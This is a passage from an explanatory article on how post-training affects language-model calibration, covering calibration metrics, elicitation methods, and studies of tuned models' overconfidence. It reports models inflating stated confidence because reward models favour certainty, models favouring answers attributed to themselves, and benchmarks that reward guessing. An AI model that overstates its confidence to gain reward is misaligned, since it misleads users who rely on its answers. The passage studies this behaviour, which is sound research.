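A lower Brier score is better. For the top answers of the model in the example, the score is 0.7 × 0.09² + 0.3 × 0.91², or 0.254. If the model had given its top option a probability of 0.70 instead, it would have scored 0.210. Like cross-entropy, the Brier score is a proper loss. However, it combines calibration with how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

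AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Plaut and colleagues give the example of a model whose confidence is 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it is still miscalibrated. The table compares it with two models whose confidence is the same on every question. All three models are right on 70% of questions, and the scores use only each model's top answer.

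| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.254 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong | 0.31 | 0.199 | 1 |

The last model has the worst ECE and the best score on the other two measures. It would be very useful to someone who had seen a few of its answers marked right or wrong, because discarding every answer with a confidence below 0.85 would remove every mistake. But someone who took 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of being right would be wrong every time. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would not change if tuning raised them all by the same amount.

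The Brier score also comes in top-answer and all-option versions, and the top-answer version can favour a weaker model. A model that guesses at random among four options, with 25% confidence, scores 0.188, which beats the 0.210 of the calibrated model that is right 70% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem on programming tasks, where small models could get good Brier scores because almost none of their programs worked, which made the outcome easy to predict. Averaging over all options puts the two models in the expected order. The guessing model still scores 0.188, while the better model scores 0.120 if it gives each of the other options 10%.

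By the same arithmetic, at least some of the Brier scores from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues appear to be calculated on top answers alone, although they describe averaging over all four options. In their first experiment, the tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, answers 58% of MMLU questions correctly and has a Brier score of 0.416. With all four options averaged, a model with that accuracy cannot score above about 0.36, however badly it does on the other 42%. On top answers alone, a model that is almost certain of every top answer would score about 0.42. Their ECEs may also be calculated on top answers alone.

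### Lettered options and P(True)

All these measures require a value for the model's confidence, which researchers can obtain in several ways. OpenAI's GPT-4 test used the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters. This method requires access to token probabilities and a question with a fixed set of answers.

Measured calibration depends on the question format. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the prompt has to list the options before the model answers. Otherwise the model's probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". They found poorer calibration when the model had to write out its chosen option in full. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also hurt calibration, because even their largest model chose it too rarely.

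Another difficulty is that tuned models may begin with "Sure" or "Certainly" before giving a letter. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 6% to A, 2% to the other three letters combined, and 92% to various opening words. Rescaling the letter probabilities to add up to 100% gives A a confidence of 75%, even though the model had only an 8% chance of starting with any letter. Plaut and colleagues instead let each model write its response and took the probability of the first option letter to appear. About 87% of responses began with a letter in the requested format. They tested only tuned models because many base models did not follow the format, which makes it difficult to compare the two.

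For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True). The model first writes an answer. The researcher then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". Xie and colleagues used a version of this in the TriviaQA test described above. The method works for any answer that someone can check, such as a date, a proof or a computer program.

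P(True) also needs token probabilities, and it depends heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, the base models in the Anthropic study gave probabilities close to 50% for most of their own answers and were poorly calibrated. Twenty examples improved calibration considerably. A model may also find its own answers harder to judge than someone else's, because it generates answers that it already rates as plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models gave the same answer a higher P(True) when the prompt attributed it to the model than when it attributed it to the user.

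### Confidence in words

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. The model can write a percentage or choose a phrase, and the researcher needs only the text, so this works with any model that follows instructions. It is also closer to what users see, since they can't see the token probabilities.

Researchers must convert confidence phrases into numbers before they can compute an ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", and spaced them evenly from 0 to 1, so "high" counts as 0.83 and "very high" as complete certainty. If a model says "very high" about answers that are right 90% of the time, this scale gives an error of ten percentage points, though few people would call the model overconfident for using those words.

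Percentages avoid that problem but bring back the problem with bins. In Dai and Wang's tests, each model's three most common numbers, usually round ones such as 90 or 95, made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Moving a bin edge slightly can therefore shift a large share of the ratings into another bin. Changing the scale also changed the results, so a study that uses a scale from 0 to 20 is not directly comparable with one that uses percentages.

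The percentage a model writes to express its confidence may not match its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can be well calibrated on either measure and poorly calibrated on the other, and they ask researchers to state which they tested.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. In their theorem, Nakkiran and colleagues define confidence as the total probability of the most likely group of answers with the same meaning. To estimate it, they sample many responses at a temperature of 1, use a second language model to reduce each to a short answer, and calculate the share of responses in the largest group. They count the model as right if that group matches the reference answer. The model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy across a set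 of questions.

This method works without token probabilities or lettered options, but it needs many responses to each question and a second model that groups them correctly. Measured confidence falls if that model treats two wordings of one answer as different answers, and rises if it merges two different answers. Researchers also have to report the temperature, because almost any model will repeat itself and appear certain at a temperature near zero.

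A study that draws only a few samples from a model tends to overestimate its confidence. If the model is evenly split between two answers, one of them will usually come out ahead by luck in ten samples, and the more common answer will make up about 62% of the responses on average, rather than 50%.

### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what a token probability means. For example, a model's reasoning might lead to A in 70% of runs and to B in the other 30%, and the model might then write the matching letter with 99% probability. The probability of that letter would suggest 99% confidence. Repeating the whole process and comparing the final answers would give 70% for A, but would require a full chain of reasoning for each sample.

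Companies often withhold the token probabilities of reasoning models. Plaut and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini for this reason. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5-series models return the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). The same user still got logprobs from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a poster reports that even gpt-5-chat, a variant that does not reason, returned none.

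Researchers also cannot always switch the reasoning off. OpenAI's documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* lists settings from low to maximum effort, but none that makes the model answer immediately. GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model, has such a setting, according to OpenAI's model guide. For a model like GPT-6 Astra, outside researchers can still use stated confidence and repeated sampling, but they cannot repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 test, which measured the probabilities of the answer letters before the model had written anything.

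## Answer probabilities before and after tuning

OpenAI's plot for GPT-4 is the best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration. Anthropic researchers had observed the same effect a year earlier, and outside researchers have since repeated the comparison on open-weight models. Tuned models are usually more overconfident than their base versions, but it is less clear which part of post-training causes this.

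### Anthropic's models in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues tested base models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU, every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench (a large public collection of tests for language models) and three other sets. When the prompt listed lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave the letters roughly matched how often those letters were correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included five solved examples.

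Calibration held up even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues gives no reason to expect it. Listing the answer options probably helped. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on TruthfulQA, but this pattern disappeared when the prompt listed the true answer alongside the popular one.

The Anthropic team then ran what they called a quick experiment on versions of the same base models that had been trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models' calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 fixed most of the problem on three different tests.

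A temperature of 2.5 raises every probability to the power 0.4 and rescales. If this undoes the tuning, then tuning must have done roughly the opposite and raised the base model's probabilities to the power 2.5. A base model that gave its top option 70% and the other three 10% each would end up giving the top option about 98%. Doubtful answers would still get lower probabilities than safer ones, but within a narrow range near certainty. One would expect typicality bias to have this effect.

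Kadavath and colleagues note a similar pattern in earlier Anthropic work on gender bias, where RLHF models scored about the same as a base model run at a lower temperature. This hinted in 2022 that the same sharpening of answer probabilities affects both exam answers and socially loaded ones.

They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Later evidence suggests this concern was justified. In one DPO-tuned model that Xiao and colleagues plotted, the top-answer ECE was 0.195, and the best single temperature reduced it only to 0.113.

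### The GPT-4 plot

OpenAI reported an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 for the base GPT-4 model on a subset of MMLU, and 0.074 for the post-trained model on the same questions. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal of the calibration plot. The error therefore grew about tenfold, but from a very low level.

Tuning did not make the model worse at exams. The base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of OpenAI's exam collection, and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. TruthfulQA scores rose considerably. A model can improve on TruthfulQA while becoming less calibrated, because the score depends on whether the model picks the true answer, not on how confident it is.

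The 0.074 is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not report which MMLU questions were in the subset, how many there were, or how many the model got right. It also did not report which stage of post-training caused the change.

Measured calibration error depends on the choice of questions. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) lists the calibration error of Llama-2-Chat 70B, a tuned model from Meta, for each MMLU subject. The error ranges from 0.05 in high-school government and politics to 0.37 in moral scenarios. Some of that spread is noise, since many subjects have few questions, but a subset heavy in law and ethics would still give a different calibration error from one heavy in school subjects.

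Accuracy on the subset matters too, because it limits how large the error can be. A model that is completely certain of every answer has a top-answer ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. With four options, its all-option ECE is half of that. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly, which puts the all-option limit at 0.068, slightly below the figure OpenAI reported. If that figure covers all four options, as the plot does, and the error was all overconfidence, then either the subset was harder for the tuned model than MMLU as a whole or the prompts were different. The reported figure would mean that the model was certain of nearly every answer if it got 85% of the subset right, but much less overconfident if it got 70% right, because the limit would then be 0.15, about twice the reported error.

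*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, from the same month, reports a more favourable result for GPT-4. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a similar probability. But this compares two generations of model and doesn't measure the effect of tuning on either.

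### Six open models, with and without the chat template

Most studies test tuned models in chat format, with the question in a user's message and the answer in the assistant's reply, but test base models on plain text. A gap between the two could therefore come from the format rather than the tuning. To separate these effects, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each tuned model with and without the chat template (the markers that divide a conversation into messages). In both cases the prompt ended with "Answer:", which kept the models from opening with a word like "Certainly".

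The study used MMLU questions and six pairs of open-weight models. Each pair was a base model and its tuned version, with a smaller and a larger pair from each of three families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. The average expected calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models given plain text and 0.220 for the tuned models in chat format, so tuning accounts for about five-sixths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the chat format.

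| Model | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, plain text | Tuned ECE, chat template | Share of wrong answers, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |

Like the Brier scores from the same experiment, these ECEs almost certainly cover top answers only. If they covered all options, overconfidence could not push Gemma 3 4B's ECE above about 0.21, and the table lists twice that. If only top answers count, the last column is the largest ECE that overconfidence can produce. Gemma 3 4B has reached that limit because it answers with near-total certainty and gets 42% of the questions wrong. Gemma 3 27B is at 96% of its limit, so small size does not explain the overconfidence. Qwen3 30B is at about four-fifths of its limit, and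 both Llama models are at a little over half. The developers used different post-training methods, which seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

OpenAI's ECE of 0.074 for GPT-4 covers all answer options, so we have to double it to compare it with the top-answer ECEs of these six tuned models. The result is roughly 0.15, towards the lower end of their range.

The test probably used only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, because fifteen of the eighteen accuracies that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report are exact multiples of 1/285. On so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a top-answer ECE of around 0.05 by chance, so some of the base models may have no real calibration error. The increase after tuning is much too large to be noise in most of the pairs, but the effect of the template is less certain. It ranges from 0.002 to 0.049,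 and the evidence for it is mainly that it goes in the same direction in all six models. In a similar earlier experiment on Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, He and colleagues found that putting the questions in dialogue form made little difference to the ECE when the prompt included five solved examples.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured calibration with P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true. The average calibration error rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the tuned models in chat format, and the tuned model had the higher error in every pair. So the loss of calibration extends beyond choosing an answer letter.

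### Fifty answers to each question

Multiple-choice tests may be an odd way to judge a model that people use for conversation, and tuning might disturb only how the model handles the letters A, B, C and D. Nakkiran and colleagues avoided option letters by asking open questions. They measured confidence by sampling 50 answers to each question.

More than 650 evaluations covered base and tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contained maths problems (GSM8K, at grade-school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level), and the other two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). The models were given five worked examples and asked to answer with a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, on the maths problems, a chain of reasoning followed by an answer.

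Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. Whether they replied in a word or a sentence made little difference. The result for small models differs from Kadavath and colleagues' finding that calibration improves with size. Both findings can be true, because small models may have trouble with the lettered format, which open questions don't require.

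Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, typically through overconfidence, as one would expect after training that maximises a reward. On GSM8K, however, both base and tuned models were underconfident when they reasoned before answering. Suppose 20 of a model's 50 solutions to a problem end in the right number and the other 30 are spread over many wrong ones. The right number is then the most common answer, but the model's confidence in it is only 40%. If this happens on nearly every question, the model is right nearly every time at 40% confidence. On the harder maths problems, tuned models that reasoned first were overconfident again.

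Nakkiran and colleagues could examine the stages of post-training separately for one family of models. They compared the base model Mistral-7B with two tuned versions from the open Zephyr series, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this result, since only the DPO stage departs from cross-entropy.

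### Whether supervised fine-tuning is also to blame

He et al. came to a different conclusion. They compared Meta's Llama models with tuned versions on seven multiple-choice tasks, and every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Academic researchers had made one of the tuned models, Vicuna, by fine-tuning the first Llama on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, without RLHF or any other preference tuning. Even so, the 33-billion-parameter Vicuna was clearly overconfident on MMLU, while Llama was close to calibrated with nearly the same accuracy.

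The researchers then tracked a 7-billion-parameter Llama model through training, using published checkpoints from the AlpacaFarm project. Its confidence on MMLU rose after supervised fine-tuning and again after PPO. They also ran supervised fine-tuning on Llama-2 7B themselves, and its confidence rose too. Confidence increased at every stage they tested, regardless of how accuracy changed.

Their explanation starts from the observation that a model faces two kinds of uncertainty when it sees a multiple-choice question. It may be unsure which option is right, and it may be unsure whether to begin its reply with a letter at all. In symbols,

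$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

where x is the question, y is the reply and F is the format of that reply. If a base model has a 20% chance of opening with a letter, and would choose A 70% of the time when it does, it gives A a probability of 14%. A few solved examples in the prompt bring the 20% close to 100% and leave the 70% alone, which is why base models look underconfident without examples and calibrated with them. He and colleagues argue that good tuning would do the same, teaching the format without touching the choice of answer. Ordinary tuning changes both.

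In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether pairs of Quora questions were duplicates, replying "(A)" or "(B)". One version learned only from the opening bracket, another only from the letter, and a third from both. On the exam questions in MMLU, the bracket-only version was about as well calibrated as the base model given solved examples, while the other two were overconfident. So brief supervised training on an unrelated two-option task, without preferences or rewards, was enough to make a model overconfident.

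This is hard to reconcile with the theory that cross-entropy protects calibration. He et al. say that supervised training causes overconfidence because each example presents one answer as certainly correct. That can't be the whole reason, since pretraining also uses only one continuation of each passage and still produces calibrated models.

The argument does work if the model memorises its training examples. After several passes through a small dataset, it gets nearly all of them right, so it minimises its training loss by being nearly certain of its answers, and it may stay that certain on new questions. Nakkiran et al. describe the same process in image classifiers, which become overconfident because developers often keep training them after the loss on unseen data has begun to rise, as accuracy is still improving. Language model developers generally stop pretraining before that point,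 but fine-tuning can go past it. He et al. trained Llama-2 on its fine-tuning data three times, and they limited the number of parameters that could change because they expected the Quora data to cause overfitting. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore harm calibration only when it is long or narrow, though neither group tested this directly.

The source of the training data could also affect calibration. If a preference-tuned model such as ChatGPT writes the examples, a model that matches their frequencies will copy some of the tuned model's sharpness. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that named instruction tuning and synthetic data as the main causes of miscalibration. But synthetic data does not always have this effect. The supervised Zephyr model also learned from dialogues that ChatGPT had written, and it stayed fairly well calibrated.

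The tests also differed. Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among free answers, while He and colleagues measured the probabilities of option letters, and supervised training could sharpen one more than the other. Running both measures on both sets of checkpoints would do much to settle the question.

The two groups do agree that preference tuning added overconfidence in both lineages, beyond whatever effect supervised fine-tuning had. But both lineages consist of 7-billion-parameter models, and GPT-4's post-training included both stages and probably much more data. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole rise from 0.007 to 0.074 to preference tuning.

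### Reinforcement learning without human preferences

Developers now also train models with verifiable rewards. A program checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. This training uses no human raters or reward model, so it should not cause overconfidence if raters' tastes are the only cause.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and by the end it barely varied between answers. Because expected calibration error (ECE) can fall simply when a model gets more answers right, they also computed the error over only those bins where confidence exceeded accuracy. On AIME24, problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, that error rose from 0.312 to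 0.362.

Like Xie and colleagues, Ma and colleagues started from a post-trained model rather than a base model. They used Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already post-trained, and its average ECE over five maths benchmarks was 0.435 before they trained it further. Their experiment shows that training with verifiable rewards can make an overconfident model more overconfident, but it does not show how that training would affect a calibrated model.

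They define confidence as the probability of the whole written solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. For a 300-token solution with an average probability of 99% per token, that product is about 5%, so the values of 0.88 and 0.98 are probably averages per token. If so, they measure how confidently the model predicted each token, which is only loosely related to whether the final answer is correct.

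Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a term rewarding entropy, any model that maximises accuracy must put all its probability on a single correct solution. But their objective allows this without requiring it, because accuracy is the total probability of correct solutions. A model that divides all its probability among five correct solutions is as accurate as one that always writes the same correct solution.

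A better argument applies to overconfident models. The solutions a model is more confident in are usually also more often correct. When this holds, a training step that makes correct solutions more likely tends to raise the model's average confidence too. If that confidence is already above the model's accuracy, better calibration requires lowering it. In experiments on AIME24, two earlier methods that mixed a calibration reward into the accuracy reward lowered the calibration error but also somewhat reduced accuracy.

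### Models since GPT-4

OpenAI published a comparison of calibration before and after tuning in 2023. No developer appears to have published one since, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say their review of nine recent model families may have missed isolated cases.

The omission matters less for Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, three of the nine families, because their base weights are public, which let outsiders make the comparisons above. Only the developers have the base models for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

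Outsiders can still measure the confidence that such models state in words. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) gives figures for two small OpenAI models on tasks such as rating how funny an edited headline is. On that task, the ECE of their stated confidence was 0.33 for GPT-5-mini and 0.27 for GPT-5-nano. On one scale for the emotional tone of a text, it was 0.62 and 0.45. These errors are large, but people often disagree about humour and tone, so the tasks are hardly comparable to MMLU. Outsiders also can't tell how much of the error comes from tuning without the base models.

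## Confidence that models put into words

People who use ChatGPT or Claude almost never see token probabilities, so a model with distorted probabilities could still serve them well if it stated its confidence accurately when asked. In 2023, tuned models seemed to do this fairly well. Later studies that compared models before and after tuning found that tuning also makes stated confidence less accurate, partly because reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt.

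### Written confidence and repeated samples

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, put questions from three datasets to five tuned models: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 in TruthfulQA. They estimated each model's own probability from its agreement among ten samples, and compared this with the probability the model wrote down beside its best guess. Some prompts asked for several guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers then scored the most probable one. The expected calibration errors (ECEs) for GPT-4 were:

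| Dataset | Ten samples | Written, one guess | Written, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

ChatGPT and Claude 2 gave broadly similar results, and written confidence often had at most half the error of sampled confidence. On SciQ, asking GPT-4 for a single guess barely helped, and nearly all the improvement came from asking for four guesses. Tian and colleagues compare this to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not help.

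Estimating a model's confidence from ten samples can overstate it, but using twenty did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration. The researchers also measured the models' accuracy on only their more confident answers. On TriviaQA and SciQ, selecting GPT-4's answers by written confidence worked about as well as selecting them by sampling, so the gain there was mostly that the written numbers were closer to its actual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, written confidence was also better for selecting correct answers.

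The advantage was weaker in other models. Claude 1's single written guesses were worse calibrated than its samples on two of the three datasets, and Llama-2-70B-Chat improved less consistently than the GPT models.

### Base and tuned models

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of reading confidence from the same tuned model. They did not ask base models to state their confidence, so their results don't show whether tuning harmed the calibration of stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared stated confidence in base and tuned models, using the six pairs of open models from their token-probability experiment. For each MMLU question, they presented the four options as the answer, one at a time, and asked the model how likely each was to be correct.

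When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the average ECE was 0.39 for the base models, 0.55 for the tuned models given plain text and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. When they chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", the average ECE was 0.34 for the base models and 0.50 for the tuned models in chat format. In all six pairs, the tuned model in chat format was worse calibrated than its base model on both measures.

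These errors are far larger than GPT-4's 0.056, partly because of the scoring. Three of every four answers in this test are wrong by design, so a model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer that the model rated most likely.

The two studies are compatible because tuning can make both written and sampled confidence less accurate and still leave written confidence the better of the two. Their results still conflict somewhat on P(True), which reads confidence from token probabilities. In the tuned open models, P(True) had an average error of 0.29 in chat format, less than half that of the written percentages. For ChatGPT, Tian and colleagues found that P(True) had the larger error, although they had to estimate it from samples. The open models may be worse at putting confidence into words than OpenAI's were, or models may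 be less able to express doubt in words about an answer that the prompt has already supplied.

Base models were already poor at stating their confidence in words, even though the probabilities they gave to option letters were close to calibrated, and tuning made their stated confidence worse.

### Ownership bias

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that tuned models assign higher confidence to an answer when it appears to be their own. To test this, they showed each model the same question and answer twice, once with the answer in the assistant's message, as if the model had just given it, and once with the answer in the user's message.

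The models stated higher confidence in the first layout, by an average of 18 percentage points when they wrote a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase. The researchers call this ownership bias. With written percentages, the difference was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The bias also appeared on maths problems, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the one proprietary model they tested, the difference was 11 points for percentages and 22 for phrases.

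Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. The researchers suggest that a model treats an answer in its own message as one it had reason to choose. In the main experiment, though, the model had not chosen the answers, since the researchers inserted all four options in turn. The percentage prompts also used "your answer" in one layout and "the answer" in the other, so the answer's position may not explain the whole effect.

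The finding suggests a fix that needs one more query and no retraining. After the model answers, the user or a program copies the question and answer into a new user message and asks how likely the answer is to be correct. On MMLU, moving the answer to the user's message lowered the average ECE by 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. Subtracting these reductions from the chat-format averages above leaves about 0.43 for percentages and 0.24 for phrases, compared with 0.39 and 0.34 for the base models.

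The models were still overconfident. Because only one of the four options can be right, their confidence in the options should add up to 100%. The total was 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answer was in the assistant's message, and 135% to 243% when it was in the user's.

### What reward models teach about confidence

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared models that had only supervised fine-tuning with versions further trained with PPO or DPO. They asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each answer on CommonsenseQA. The supervised models used a wide range of scores, while the preference-tuned ones gave mostly high scores.

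Leng and colleagues then looked for the cause in the reward models. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models, and added a random confidence score to the end of each response. When they compared two copies of the same response, one with a score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. A model trained with such a reward model can get a higher reward by stating more confidence, without improving its answer.

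Ordinary preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably learned this preference from other signs of confidence. The researchers tried two changes to PPO to counter it.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on responses with confidence scores attached. Let y_c be the response that won a comparison and y_r the one that lost, with h a high confidence score and l a low one. The extra training minimises

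$$-\log \sigma\big(R(y_c,h)-R(y_c,l)\big)\;-\;\log \sigma\big(R(y_r,l)-R(y_r,h)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where R is the reward. The reward model learns to prefer high confidence on winning responses and low confidence on losing ones. This requires no answer key, but it ties confidence to what raters preferred. If they chose a persuasive falsehood, the reward model learns that high confidence suits it.

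PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. The program removes the stated confidence from the response, scores the rest, and computes

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a response that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from a response that scores one point below average.

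Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with each method and tested them on six datasets. Ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but made stated confidence less reliable than after supervised fine-tuning. Both new methods had lower calibration error than ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, PPO-M cut Llama3-8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Asking for confidence during training without correcting the reward model worked less well, which supports the researchers' diagnosis.

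Neither method directly rewards an accurate percentage. The PPO-C adjustment is linear in the stated confidence s, so the expected reward is highest at 100% when the response is likely to score above average, and at 0% when it is likely to score below average. Rewarding a model for correct answers has the same weakness. PPO-M compares only high scores with low ones, so it gives little guidance on when a model should say 50%. Both methods make confidence follow response quality more closely, but their objectives would not stop a model from using only the two ends of the scale.

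### Hedges and plain statements

Most people judge a model's confidence from its wording and never ask for a percentage. To study this wording, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4, questions from MMLU in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Without special instructions, the models almost never expressed any confidence in their answers. When prompted to do so, most models used expressions of certainty more often than hedges such as "I think" or "maybe". Only 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

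Among OpenAI's older models, the base model davinci and the supervised model text-davinci-002 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while text-davinci-003, trained with reinforcement learning (PPO), did the opposite. Zhou and colleagues also tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capital cities. It gave an average score of 4.03 to answers that opened plainly, 0.82 to those that opened by stressing certainty, and −1.86 to those that opened with a hedge.

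Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged wording implies that people would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. But in the human judgements used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones, and raters preferred hedged texts only 9% less often than plain texts. The reward model seems to penalise hedging far more than the raters did, although the test used stock openings rather than full responses like those in the training data.

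The raters also slightly preferred plain texts to those that stressed certainty. This fits Leng and colleagues' results better than it first appears. They compared high confidence scores with low ones, so their reward models may have penalised doubt more than they rewarded certainty.

Readers tend to treat an answer as confident when its wording expresses neither certainty nor doubt. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on answers with plain openings about 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with phrases like "I'm certain it's". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

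Overconfidence also did lasting harm to people's decisions. In a game of 50 rounds with feedback, one group saw five wrong answers expressed with certainty in the first 20 rounds. Its members made the right choice in only 86% of the rounds where the wording was reliable. A group that saw five correct answers with needless hedges recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the difference is large.

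Newer open models still hedge too little for their hedging to be informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, on 142 factual questions. The models did not hedge in 75% of their wrong answers. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged ones 40% of the time. Using the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones gave an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

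The researchers also removed essential information from each question, so that one about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. They hedged in 27% of their wrong guesses, not significantly more than the 22% for wrong answers to the complete questions. The models had instructions to give accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged some hedging.

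### Guessing when "I don't know" earns nothing

A calibrated base model may not express its uncertainty in words. The uncertainty may show only when the model is sampled repeatedly and gives a different birthday for the same person each time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such errors follow from calibration when facts have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach it to answer "I don't know" in these cases.

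"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the usual way of grading models discourages them from admitting uncertainty. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right will score better on average by guessing than by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess.

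*Nature* published a later version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because it answers nearly all of them. But it also gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

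Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

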